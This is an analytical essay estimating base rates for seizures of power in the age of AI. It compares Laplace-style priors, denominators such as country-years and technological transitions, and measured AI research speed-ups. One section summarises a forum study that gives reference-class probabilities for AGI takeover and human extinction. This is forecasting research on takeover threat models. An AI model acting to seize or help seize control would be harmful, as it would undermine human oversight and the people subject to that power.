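Under Laplace's rule, anything that can be counted in this way will happen eventually. The chance of a successful seizure of power in the United States reaches 50% over the next 238 years and approaches 100% as the forecast gets longer. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative in 1932, which Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, explain and correct. It starts with a 50% chance that the event never happens and applies Laplace's prior to the other 50%. After n quiet units, the chance that the event is possible at all has fallen to 1 / (n + 2), so the chance of at least one event in the next m units is

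P = 1 / (n + 2) × m / (n + m + 1)

For the next transition after three without a seizure, this gives 4% instead of 20%. For the United States, with years as the unit, it gives about 1 in 7,300. The idea resembles the split-population model of Beger and colleagues, in which some countries are practically immune.

The American figure is much too confident, and it depends heavily on the size of the time unit. Counting in months gives about 1 in 87,000. Laplace's prior gives even odds of a seizure in the first month if one is possible, so a record with no seizures looks like overwhelming evidence that one is impossible. A more sensible prior avoids most of this problem. If it gives a 1% chance of a seizure in the first year, assuming one is possible, the eight-year risk is about 0.5%, and properly converting the prior into months hardly changes the result.

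Even 0.5% assumes that a country that has been immune stays immune, which advanced AI could change.

### Start dates and survivors

The estimate depends on the year chosen as the start of the American record. Starting in 1789 gives an eight-year risk of 3.3%, and starting with the Declaration of Independence in 1776 gives 3.1%, but starting after the Civil War in 1865 gives 4.7% and starting in 1945 gives 8.9%. The years without a seizure before 1945 are evidence, so a forecaster needs a reason to discard them. Davidson suggests starting the count at a point before which the absence of the event is only weak evidence about its chance afterwards. For a seizure of the presidency, 1789 is a natural choice, though someone who thinks that only a modern state can be seized with AI might choose a much later date.

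The choice of start year matters less when the first-trial probability is lower. At 1/100 per year, the estimates for 1789 and 1945 are 2.3% and 4.3%. Another option is to include the early years but give them less weight. Davidson considered starting the AGI count in 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work. When all those years counted equally, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 fell to about 0.2%. Weighting them by population, economic growth or technological progress reduced the roughly seven thousand years before 1956 to the equivalent of 139 to 220 modern ones. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the estimate was then 4% to 5%, about half the estimate from a 1956 start.

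Survivorship is a harder problem. Suppose a hundred countries each had a 1% yearly hazard of a successful seizure. After 237 years, about nine of them would have a clean record by luck alone. Laplace's rule would give each of the nine a 3.3% risk over the next eight years, but their true risk would be 7.7%. The mistake is to treat a country picked for its clean record as if it had been picked in advance. Forecasters can reply that they study the United States because it has many of the leading AI companies. This is only a partial answer, because political stability may be part of the reason the companies are there.

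If a catastrophe had killed everyone, no forecaster would be around to record it, so any forecaster is guaranteed to see a clean record. This is a serious concern for human extinction but a weak one for coups, since people in countries that have had coups can still count them. One common correction assumes that we are equally likely to be observing at any point in a quiet spell. After T quiet years, the chance that the spell ends within the next t years is then t / (T + t). Sevilla and Erdil note that their imaginary event has the same effect, since it gives the same formula.

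### Borrowing evidence from other countries

Laplace's rule, applied to the United States alone, uses no data from other countries. The simplest way to include that data is to base the first-trial probability on it. Using the 3.5% average for all country-years gives N of about 29 and an eight-year risk of 2.9%. Using Europe's rate of four successful coups in roughly 2,000 country-years gives N = 500 and an eight-year risk of 1.1%.

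Statistical models can also pool countries according to their traits. The political scientist Daniel Treisman estimated the yearly risk of democratic breakdown from income, growth, political history and the politics of neighbouring countries. Good Authority reports that the American risk reached almost 1 in 25 in the 19th century, rose a little during the Great Depression and was below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. The 2016 figure implies a risk of less than 0.3% over eight years, under a tenth of what Laplace's rule gives. A democratic breakdown isn't quite the same event as a seizure of power, but the two overlap heavily. In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), Treisman adds that the American risk is far lower than that of any democracy that has failed.

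That comparison is reassuring, but few countries have been as rich and as democratic for as long as the United States. Suppose there were 25 such countries, each with 40 years without a breakdown. Laplace's rule applied to these 1,000 country-years gives each country a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 0.8% over eight years. That record alone would be too short to establish a risk as low as 1 in 3,000 a year. The model's estimate therefore depends on extending a pattern from poorer and younger democracies, where breakdowns did occur.

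A low estimate can also precede a breakdown. The model's estimated risk for Chile in 1972, the year before Augusto Pinochet's coup, was below 7%, even though it was 203 times the American figure. Stanford FSI's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, a summary of a talk by Treisman, says an erosion in the quality of American democracy remains quite plausible, though a breakdown is very unlikely.

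Pooling data across countries is still the best way to correct for both survivorship bias and the neglect of similar countries, because it includes countries where someone seized power. It helps less if AI weakens the protection that wealth and long democratic experience have given so far.

### Disputed attempts

The United States has had no successful seizures of power, but the numerator for attempts depends on how one classifies the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Two days after the attack, the Cline Center was still unsure whether it met two of the center's five criteria for a coup. The center could not tell whether the attackers had organised in advance, or whether they wanted to change who controlled the government and not merely disrupt its work.

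By 27 January, court documents and first-hand accounts had convinced the center on both points, and it classified the attack as an attempted coup by dissidents. In December 2022, after witnesses had testified to a House committee, it also labeled the attack an attempted self-coup because there was credible evidence that President Trump had been actively involved in trying to displace the authority of Congress. The center lets users of its data decide whether to count attacks by people outside the government.

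The older American entries are uncertain too. Poynter mentioned only the foiled conspiracy of 1948, but KION, a California news station, reported a second entry from 1996, when white supremacists who wanted to found their own nation murdered an Arkansas family. Few people would call that an attempt to seize the United States.

The dispute matters because, when events are this rare, reclassifying a single one can nearly double the forecast. The center's registry covers about 81 years. If it contains no attempts, the time-invariant rule gives a 9% chance of at least one in the next eight years. Counting 6 January as an attempt raises the chance to 17%, and also counting the 1996 murders would raise it to 25%.

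## Counting by technological transition and capability jump

A long record without a seizure of power is reassuring only if there were real chances for one in those years. If the danger comes from new technologies that change what a small group can do, most of those years may have had no real chance. Each such change then counts as one chance, and a year without a seizure between changes is little evidence about the risk.

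The natural denominator is then the number of technological transitions, which gives far fewer observations than counting years. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a seizure at 10% per transition and another puts it at 1%. The probability of three transitions without a seizure is 73% (0.9³) if the first forecaster is right and 97% (0.99³) if the second is. The evidence for the second forecaster is therefore stronger by a ratio of only about four to three, and another two centuries without a transition would not change that ratio.

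A rate per transition takes more work to produce than a rate per country-year. The forecaster has to list the transitions under a stated rule, decide which states were exposed to each one, and record who gained power and how before calculating the rate.

### Lists of transitions

Starting from a published list of transitions is safer than working from memory, because a forecaster's own selection can easily determine the answer. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, sort the same history into levels. The top level contains two "production revolutions", the agricultural and the industrial. The next contains five technological transformations since 1770, a list they take from Robert Ayres that runs from coal and steam to computers and telecommunications. Each was a period of fast growth driven by a cluster of inventions. The level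 below contains general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which spread through most of the economy and make many other inventions possible.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, give six criteria for that last group. A general-purpose technology

- develops together with a cluster of technologies that support it
- makes many further inventions possible
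- works together with technologies that transform the economy, and often society and politics
- has no close substitutes
- has a wide range of applications
- starts out crude and improves over time.

The 2005 book *Economic Transformations* lists 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. About 14 date from the late 18th century or later. Other economists recognise only two or three in the same period: steam, electrification and, more doubtfully, information technology.

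Economists compiled these lists to study growth. *Engines of Power* (2021) reports that economics journals published 262 of the 365 JSTOR articles that mention general-purpose technologies, while political science and international relations journals together published 33. The lists can therefore omit technologies that matter a great deal for power. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and relations between states, though few people would call them a general-purpose technology.

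The National Interest's *Cavalry to Computer* counts as many as ten military revolutions since the 14th century. It defines a revolution as new technology combining with new tactics and organisation to make armed forces dramatically more effective, often by a factor of ten or more. The first on its list is the displacement of heavy cavalry by English archers and Swiss pikemen, and the last is nuclear weapons. The historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray count only five since about 1618, because they require a change that remade states and societies as well as armies. The Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare* groups those five into two paradigms, divided by the world wars.

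| List | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Production revolutions | Since the start of farming | 2 |
| General-purpose technologies, strict view | Since the Industrial Revolution | 2–3 |
| Technological transformations | Since 1770 | 5 |
| Military revolutions, short list | Since about 1618 | 5 |
| Military revolutions, long list | Since the 14th century | up to 10 |
| General-purpose technologies, broad view | Since about 9000 BC | 24 |

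Ayres's dates allow a rough check on whether technological transitions drive coups in general. Coups peaked in the mid-1960s, between the fourth transformation (1930–1950) and the fifth (from about 1980). The many newly independent states probably explain that peak better than any invention. Transitions are therefore a poor unit for counting ordinary coups, and the argument for using them applies only to seizures that would have been much harder without the new technology.

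### Capability jumps

A capability jump is narrower than a transition and easier to measure. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a metric had been rising by two units a year, reached 600 five years ago, and is now at 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It calls a discontinuity robust if it is also a clear break from the earlier trend, which is a matter of judgement.

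The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 case studies, including ship size, explosives and chess programs. They found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, which came from 63 events. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, a shorter update, adds five events that produced robust but moderate discontinuities. It favors counting events because one event can cause jumps in several measures, and researchers can define any number of similar measures.

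Even if one counts only large, robust discontinuities, one can state their frequency in several ways. There were 14 of them (from the ten events), or 0.37 per trend. On average, they made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend, and each trend had 0.001 per year. At that yearly rate, one should expect to wait a thousand years for such a jump in a single measure, but only ten years for one among a hundred unrelated measures. These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

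This unit's main attraction is that its inclusion rule doesn't mention power, so the list contains jumps that changed nothing politically. But many of the jumps are irrelevant to forecasting power seizures. The ten largest and clearest include early nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, as well as the George Washington Bridge in New York and a superconducting material. Only three or four of the ten are weapons, depending on whether one counts the bomber that made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

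Some important changes also fail to qualify. AlexNet, the neural network whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest helped start the current era of AI, did not produce even a ten-year discontinuity in the error rate. Breech-loading rifles did not produce one in the firing rate of guns either.

The count also depends on how one extends the earlier trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven moderate discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one fits a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential one.

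### Who gained power

The long list of military revolutions is convenient for working out the numerator because *Cavalry to Computer* describes who benefited. In the 1420s, cannon began to bring down city walls that had held out until the food ran short. Artillery was expensive, and by 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on it as on traditional equipment. The richest rulers therefore gained the most. They used artillery against weaker neighbours and against powerful nobles in their own countries, which helped to centralise authority in France and Spain.

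Whether this was a seizure of power depends on the definition. It resembles a ruler's escape from a ruling coalition, but it took decades, and it is hard to say which rules the kings broke.

Napoleon is the opposite case. He seized power in November 1799, and one of the ten revolutions is named after him, but his soldiers cleared the legislature with bayonets, which armies had carried for a century. Lighter cannon and mass conscription made him formidable abroad and contributed to the reputation that made the coup possible, but he probably did not need them to clear the chamber. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) warn in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, a study of general-purpose technologies, that the order of events in the historical cases does not establish what caused what.

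A strict forecaster would therefore credit no seizures to the ten revolutions, a more lenient one would credit artillery, and a very lenient one would add Napoleon. If s out of n transitions led to a seizure, the Jeffreys prior puts the risk at the next one at

(s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

The table applies the same three totals to other lists, to show how far the denominator moves the estimate.

| Denominator | No seizures | One | Two |
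|---|---|---|---|
| 2 production revolutions | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| 5 technological transformations | 8% | 25% | 42% |
| 10 military revolutions | 4.5% | 14% | 23% |
| 24 general-purpose technologies | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 63 events behind capability jumps | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.9% |

The choice of list matters more than the argument over Napoleon. Going from the shortest list to the longest divides the estimate by 21 in every column, while counting two seizures instead of none multiplies it by five in every row.

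Forecasters can also give partial credit. Someone who thinks artillery was half the reason for the kings' success could enter 0.5 for s, which gives 9% with ten revolutions. This is rough, but more honest than counting a doubtful case as a one or a zero.

#### Counting the future by the same rule

Part of the gap between lists disappears if the forecaster counts the future in the same way as the past. Suppose technology deserves credit for one seizure since the late 18th century. With five transformations, the risk at the next one is 25%. With 14 general-purpose technologies, it is 1.5 / 15, or 10%. But each transformation contained 2.8 of those technologies on average (14 / 5). If the next one does too, and each carries a 10% risk, the total is

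1 − 0.9^2.8 = 26%

The two lists then agree. They disagree if the forecaster treats AI as a single general-purpose technology no more dangerous than the average one on the list. That may underestimate how big a change AI is, but a better count of past inventions would not correct the error.

### One transition, many states

Artillery spread across Europe, so this one transition gave rulers in many countries a chance to seize power. Suppose each of the ten military revolutions reached 20 states, and the only seizures were in France and Spain. The rate is then two seizures in 200 "state-transitions", or 1%. If we count whole transitions instead, the rate is one in ten, because both seizures came from the artillery transition.

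The 1% rate is the right starting point for a question about one particular country. If 20 states each had an independent 1% risk, the chance of a seizure in at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. The observed share of revolutions with a seizure is lower, at 10%, because both seizures came from the same revolution.

Deciding which states were exposed is also difficult. Few rulers could afford many of the new fortresses of the 16th century. Archers were cheap, and little Flanders raised a larger army than the kingdom of France for the Battle of Courtrai in 1302. Giving every state in Europe the same weight hides these differences. A transition can also make it harder for the few to dominate the many, as it did with archers.

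In most of these cases the gains went to a whole state. Hundley writes in *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a RAND study, that the first nation to develop and use a technological revolution in warfare is usually the one that benefits. The numerator is therefore much larger if conquest counts as a seizure of power. Three-masted sailing ships made European colonies in the Americas possible. Steamships, machine guns and antimalarial drugs later opened the interiors of Africa and Asia to conquest.

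Conquest is relevant to whether one state could dominate the rest, but it is a poor guide to whether a president will escape the control of a parliament. The record on dominance between states is mixed. The National Interest finds that no power held a prolonged monopoly during the military revolutions of the past two centuries. After Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany offset part of the advantage in about four years. But a short lead can be enough to defeat a rival. In 1940, Germany defeated France in six weeks with a new way of using tanks, aircraft and radio.

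### Vague edges and overlap

Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, asks why the book's list of general-purpose technologies includes the wheel but not the pulley, the lever or the ball-bearing. Cave and colleagues reject the requirement that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes, because gas companies competed fiercely with electricity for British households in the 1930s.

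The dates of these transitions are no clearer. Bekar and colleagues say that the computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but that exactly when is debatable. Some studies end the era of electricity in 1930, though inventors have relied on electricity ever since.

Bekar and colleagues reply that dividing any continuum into classes produces borderline cases. Economists still find it useful to distinguish monopolies from competitive industries, although many real industries lie in between. This is a good defence of the concept, but borderline cases have little effect on a base rate only when the list is long. With no seizures, adding one doubtful case to a list of 24 lowers the estimate from 2% to 1.9%, while adding one to a list of three lowers it from 12.5% to 10%.

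Overlap distorts the estimate more, because related transitions are not separate pieces of evidence. *Cavalry to Computer* describes all the military revolutions of the last two centuries as spin-offs of the Industrial and Scientific Revolutions. Merging the last five of the ten revolutions, from Napoleon to nuclear weapons, into one leaves six. If none of them led to a seizure, the estimate rises from 4.5% to 7%.

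Bekar and colleagues see overlap as a reason to keep the longer list, because they want to study how technologies such as computing, biotechnology and robotics affect one another. A forecaster can accept this reasoning and still avoid double counting by grouping the technologies into clusters before calculating a rate, but the clusters don't have clear boundaries either.

### Selection by hindsight

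The most serious objection to this unit is that historians remember transitions because they changed something. Suppose 20 inventions once looked capable of changing who holds power, five of them did, and one of those five led to a seizure. A historian who lists only the five finds a seizure rate of 20%, but a forecaster judging all 20 when they were new would have needed the rate across all of them, which is 5%.

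Knox and Murray's list is especially prone to this problem. Its first military revolution is the creation of the modern state in the 17th century, in which absolute monarchs in most of the successful states took control of armed forces from nobles and mercenary chiefs. This revolution is on the list partly because it shifted power, so the list can't provide independent evidence of how often new technology shifts power.

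Defenders of this unit can reply that technologies can be listed without reference to their consequences. Bekar and colleagues argue that general-purpose technologies should be defined by their technical characteristics. Lasers qualify because they have many uses, from astronomy to shop tills, even though they fitted into the existing economy without much disruption. A list that includes lasers is less biased than one that contains only upheavals. However, their third criterion requires links to technologies that transform the economy and often politics, so some selection by outcome remains.

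One could also base the list on what people believed at the time. That would add technologies that disappointed, such as hydrogen fuel cells, which Bekar and colleagues say have many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough to spread. It would also miss some of the most important cases, because few people foresaw how far computers or the Internet would spread.

Selecting technologies in hindsight is less of a problem for a forecaster who is already convinced that AI will transform the economy, because that forecaster wants the rate of power seizure among technologies that did so. The selection is legitimate as long as technologies are chosen for their effect on the economy, because choosing them for their effect on power would assume part of the answer.

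### A forum study of takeover by AI

The forum study "AGI Catastrophe and Takeover: Some Reference Class-Based Priors" is the most extensive attempt to use several units side by side. It concerns AI systems taking control, not people using AI to take control, so none of its figures is a base rate for an AI-enabled coup. It identifies classes of past cases that resemble the arrival of superhuman AGI and, for each class, estimates the chance of human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that AI might capture, or both.

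The study distinguishes between 50-year, 10-year and per-event risks. An asteroid can strike in any year, so the risk of a strike grows with the length of the forecast. The risk from creating a dangerous invention arises when it is created, so a shorter forecast reduces that risk only if the invention might not be created within that period.

| Past cases | What the figure measures | Range | Weighted mean |
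|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Newly capable species | Share of resources captured | almost 0–50% | 6.0% |
| Alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |
| Governments and corporations | Share of resources controlled | 4.7–50% | 20% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.61–6.3% | 3.9% |
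| Major inventions | Chance of proving transformative | 1.25–17.8% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing everyone | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
| AI systems so far | Forecast share of the economy | 34–69% | 30.5% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |

The author combines the reference classes in different ways and estimates the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with means from 0.03% to 4%. For AI control over current human resources, the range is 5% to 60%, with means from 16% to 26%. The author concludes that the reference classes justify concern about AGI but mostly do not support a probability of doom above 50%.

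The averages need care because the mean for AI's share of the economy, 30.5%, is below the lowest estimate in its range, which is impossible for a properly weighted average. The weights are also based on the author's judgement, as the author acknowledges.

The row for threatening inventions shows the effect of the denominator almost in isolation. No invention has caused human extinction, and the author uses the Jeffreys prior, so the number of cases can be calculated from each published rate. A rate of 0.61% implies about 81 cases (0.5 / 82), and 6.3% implies about seven. The author counts both individual inventions and broader categories of them, which probably explains the tenfold difference between the rates.

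The study also reports the highest true rate at which a record this clean would still have at least a 1% chance of occurring. That limit is 5.5% for the longer list and 49% for the shorter one, so seven categories without a disaster don't rule out the eighth being very dangerous.

In the comments on the study, one reader objects that AGI differs too much from the past cases for the comparison to hold, and that the low figures could create a false sense of security. The author's own final probabilities are higher than the study's. The author also explains that AI could control a large share of resources while people still decide what it does with them, so even the 5% to 60% range does not measure the chance of people losing control.

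The chance that a major invention proves transformative is the most useful figure for estimating seizures by people. The study uses it as a stand-in for AI's share of resources, but it can also account for inventions that never become transitions, which lists of successful transitions leave out. If a new invention has a 13.7% chance of becoming a transition, and a transition has a 4.5% chance of leading to a seizure, the invention has a 0.6% chance of leading to a seizure (0.137 × 0.045). A forecaster who is sure that AI will be transformative can start from 4.5%.

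## Choosing a denominator for a short period of transformative AI

Five years of transformative AI would give each country five country-years, one or two rulers, an unknown number of attempts and probably a single technological transition. A forecaster who has to choose between these counts can ask four questions about each:

- Does twice as much of it bring about twice as many seizures of power?
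- Does one unit carry about as much risk as another?
- Can people count it in the past and also forecast it for the AI period?
- Can they define it without assuming the answer?

Historical data sometimes answer the first question. Coup attempts have become less frequent since the 1960s even though there are more independent countries, so something other than the number of country-years must drive the risk over the decades.

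The last question rules out some denominators that sound ideal, such as "moments when somebody could have seized power". Historians mostly recognise such a moment because somebody took advantage of it, so a list of the moments they recognise gives a rate near 100% even if seizures were rare.

| Denominator | Does risk grow with it? | Are units alike? | Countable in past and future? | Free of the answer? |
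|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country-years | Poorly over decades | No, Bolivia and Sweden differ hugely | Yes | Yes |
| Rulers | Only if new rulers are the danger | No, reigns last from days to decades | Yes, but only one or two per country ahead | Yes |
| Ruling coalitions | Unknown | No, some resist far better | Hardly, since membership is partly secret | Yes |
| Potential plotters | Yes, if they act independently | Only within a narrow group | Hardly in the past, roughly in the future | Depends on who makes the list |
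| Attempts | Yes, about half succeed | No, plotters wait for good odds | Past yes, future no | Mostly, though foiled plots are disputed |
| Technological transitions | Too few to tell | Doubtful | Disputed past, probably one ahead | Only if the list ignores effects on power |
| Capability jumps | Doubtful, most are irrelevant to power | No | Past yes, future partly | Yes |
| Years of technological progress | Untested | Doubtful | Roughly | Assumes that technology drives the danger |

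Every possible denominator has flaws, and some flaws matter more when the period is short. A count of rulers hardly distinguishes five calm years from five revolutionary ones, the number of attempts is hard to forecast, and ruling coalitions might shrink or disappear during the forecast period. The practical choice is therefore mostly between calendar time, technological progress and a single transition, with the number of potential plotters as a useful check on all three.

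### Calendar years and years of progress

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) provides a unit of technological progress that can serve as a denominator. It takes the normal pace to be a 1.25% yearly rise in productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital). A "year of progress" is then a 1.25% rise, however long it takes. A century of progress multiplies productivity by about 3.5 (1.0125¹⁰⁰), and a fiftyfold rise within one decade would count as more than 300 years of progress.

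For the period that coup datasets cover, a year of technological progress and a calendar year are almost interchangeable units. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the world's effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. Each calendar year therefore contained about one year of progress, and a rate of 3.5% per year fits the record equally well with either unit. The two units give different forecasts only when the pace of progress changes, so the coup data since 1945 cannot show which kind of year the risk followed.

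Suppose it does change, and each calendar year of the AI period contains ten years of progress. Five calendar years then contain fifty years of progress. The hazard formula gives these probabilities for the average country, at 3.5% a year, and for a very stable one with an assumed risk of 0.1%:

| Risk per year | Five calendar years | Fifty years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1 − 0.965⁵ = 16% | 1 − 0.965⁵⁰ = 83% |
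| 0.1% | 1 − 0.999⁵ = 0.5% | 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9% |

Multiplying the exposure by ten multiplies the probability by almost ten at the lower rate but by only about five at the higher rate, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

The 83% is hard to believe. It would mean that most ordinary countries have a successful coup within five years because laboratories abroad are making discoveries faster. Mutinies over unpaid wages and coups by generals who fear dismissal would not become ten times as common. The speed-up should therefore apply only to causes of seizures that become more frequent when discoveries come faster.

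If a share f of the old hazard h comes from causes that follow technology, and those causes speed up k times, the new hazard is

h × (1 − f + f × k)

With a tenfold speed-up, the five-year probabilities are:

| Share of the hazard that speeds up | Old risk of 3.5% a year | Old risk of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 29% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 48% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 62% | 2.7% |
| All | 83% | 4.9% |

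Nobody has measured f. It is probably small for ordinary coups, whose peak in the 1960s had more to do with new states than with new technology. It could be large for a seizure that depends on AI, but 3.5% would be the wrong starting rate for that event, because hardly any of the coups used to calculate it depended on a new technology. It would be a mistake to combine the high rate of ordinary coups with a speed-up that applies to a rarer kind of seizure.

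### Who gets faster

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every process in history ran ten times as fast, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. They worry that people and institutions will not keep up with technology. In their tenfold version of the 20th century, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. Institutions with fixed timetables have the same problem. A four-year presidential term would contain forty years of change before the next election.

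This matters for the denominator because a rate per year of progress has an assumption built into it, namely that society gets as many chances to respond per invention as it used to. A simple model makes the assumption visible. Suppose new technology occasionally creates an opening for a seizure of power, such as a military computer system that one official can control without anyone noticing. There are λ new openings a year. Each lasts D years before auditors, legislators or rivals close it, and during each year that it is open somebody has a chance r of using it successfully. On average λ × D openings exist at once, so

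hazard = λ × D × r

With one opening a decade, each lasting a year, and a 1% chance of a successful seizure in that year, the hazard is 0.1 × 1 × 0.01, or 0.1% a year. The table shows what happens when different parts of the process run ten times as fast. (It ignores the build-up of openings at the start.)

| What speeds up tenfold | Hazard per year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 0.5% |
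| New openings | 1% | 4.9% |
| New openings and the response to them | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| New openings and the plotters | 10% | 39% |
| New openings, the response and the plotters | 1% | 4.9% |

A rate per year of progress gives 4.9%, which is right if everything speeds up together or if only the opportunities to seize power do. It is far too low if plotters use AI to move quickly while courts and parliaments keep their old pace. If the defenders speed up along with the technology but the plotters do not, the old rate per calendar year still holds.

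Slow institutions can support either a high estimate or a low one, because they delay the response to a plot but may also delay the plot itself. Zershaaneh Qureshi, interviewing Forethought's Rose Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, objected that armies adopt new technology very slowly because of procurement rules, established suppliers and officers' distrust of things they don't understand. If a plotter needs an automated army, slow adoption limits how fast the danger can grow.

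Hadshar replied that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years under wartime pressure, and that slow habits made her more worried, because an army that holds back for years and then rushes to adopt AI won't have learned how to vet it, as it could have by adopting it gradually. She also worries that change could become too fast for people to understand what is happening, so nobody would organise against a seizure in time. In the model, this would make D longer just as λ rises.

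The reply is persuasive for a country in an arms race but weaker for most others, which have no particular reason to hurry. A forecaster might therefore apply a speed-up to two or three leading states and count calendar years for the rest.

### How much faster?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and when more researchers work at once, they duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. The number of human researchers grows far too slowly for this, at about 4% a year. But once AI systems can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, AI research effort grows fivefold every year even in the conservative scenario,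 or about ten-million-fold in a decade. After allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect to pass the threshold comfortably.

The decade in this argument begins soon after AI matches human researchers, and the extra research could take a few years to turn into technology. A five-year forecast might therefore include two years at the ordinary pace and three at ten times that pace. That makes 32 years of progress instead of 50, which lowers the probability from 4.9% to 3.2% at a rate of 0.1% per year of progress.

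Their century of progress is also an average over all fields. They argue that advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could be enough to reach it even if medicine did not advance. This average is a reasonable measure of technology but a poor measure of opportunities for seizing power, which depend much more on robots, weapons, surveillance and the use of AI in government. For example, the burst of solved mathematical problems in 2026 counts towards the average but has not given any military leader additional forces.

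Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They say people who predict a compressed century often ignore obstacles such as regulation and organisational habits. For example, an AI system might find a promising drug quickly, but testing it on patients would still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, classes AI with electricity and the internet as a transformative but "normal" technology.

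Kapoor and colleagues are not writing about coups, but their view favours calendar time as the denominator. If the pace that matters is how fast armies and ministries reorganise around AI, five years will contain about as much reorganisation as five years usually do. But they do not treat the obstacles as permanent, and in the drug example they ask how testing itself could become faster. A forecaster who accepts their view should use calendar time with a modest speed-up, and watch whether the organisations that matter for power are changing faster than before.

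#### A measured speed-up

The best measurement of acceleration so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise the staff. They attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. When they included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

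Setting k = 2 in the formula would count five calendar years as ten. A risk of 0.1% a year would then give a risk of 1.0% over the period, or between 0.6% and 1.5% for values of k from 1.3 to 3.

METR's factor of two compares AI progress now with AI progress a year or two earlier. The rate of 0.1% a year comes from decades of general technological change, during which AI contributed almost nothing. The factor of ten in a compressed century is relative to those decades, so the two factors have different baselines. An AI company could double its pace without changing how many people can seize power, and a company that had stopped accelerating could already be changing the world much faster than it changed at any time covered by the coup record.

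METR's estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, and its staff are uncertain how it relates to wider real-world capability. Later in November, METR published tests that included work requiring judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In experiments by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers also rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Planning a seizure of power is more like this open-ended work than like a programming task that a computer can mark.

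The measurement is still useful as direct evidence that the pace can change within a year, which undermines any forecast that treats calendar years as roughly interchangeable. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research itself, less than a year away. If that happens, the compressed century could begin within the period many current forecasts cover.

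Mowshowitz also points out that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone worried about a seizure by company insiders should count progress inside the companies, because insiders can use models before they are released.

### Treating the whole period as one chance

Under a threshold view, the risk of a power seizure depends mainly on whether some group gets AI good enough to replace the soldiers and officials it would otherwise need, and whether it uses that advantage before others catch up. The length of the period hardly matters, because society passes this threshold only once, whether the approach takes two years or ten.

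The probability of a seizure is then the chance of reaching the threshold during the forecast period, multiplied by the chance of a seizure if it is reached. If these are 60% over five years and 10%, the result is 6%. The chance of a seizure once the threshold is reached has to come from rates per transition. In the example of artillery spreading through Europe, 10% of military revolutions led to a seizure somewhere, but the rate per exposed state was 1%. A country at the centre of AI development is more exposed than the average state in that example, so its rate might fall between 1% and 10% or exceed 10%.

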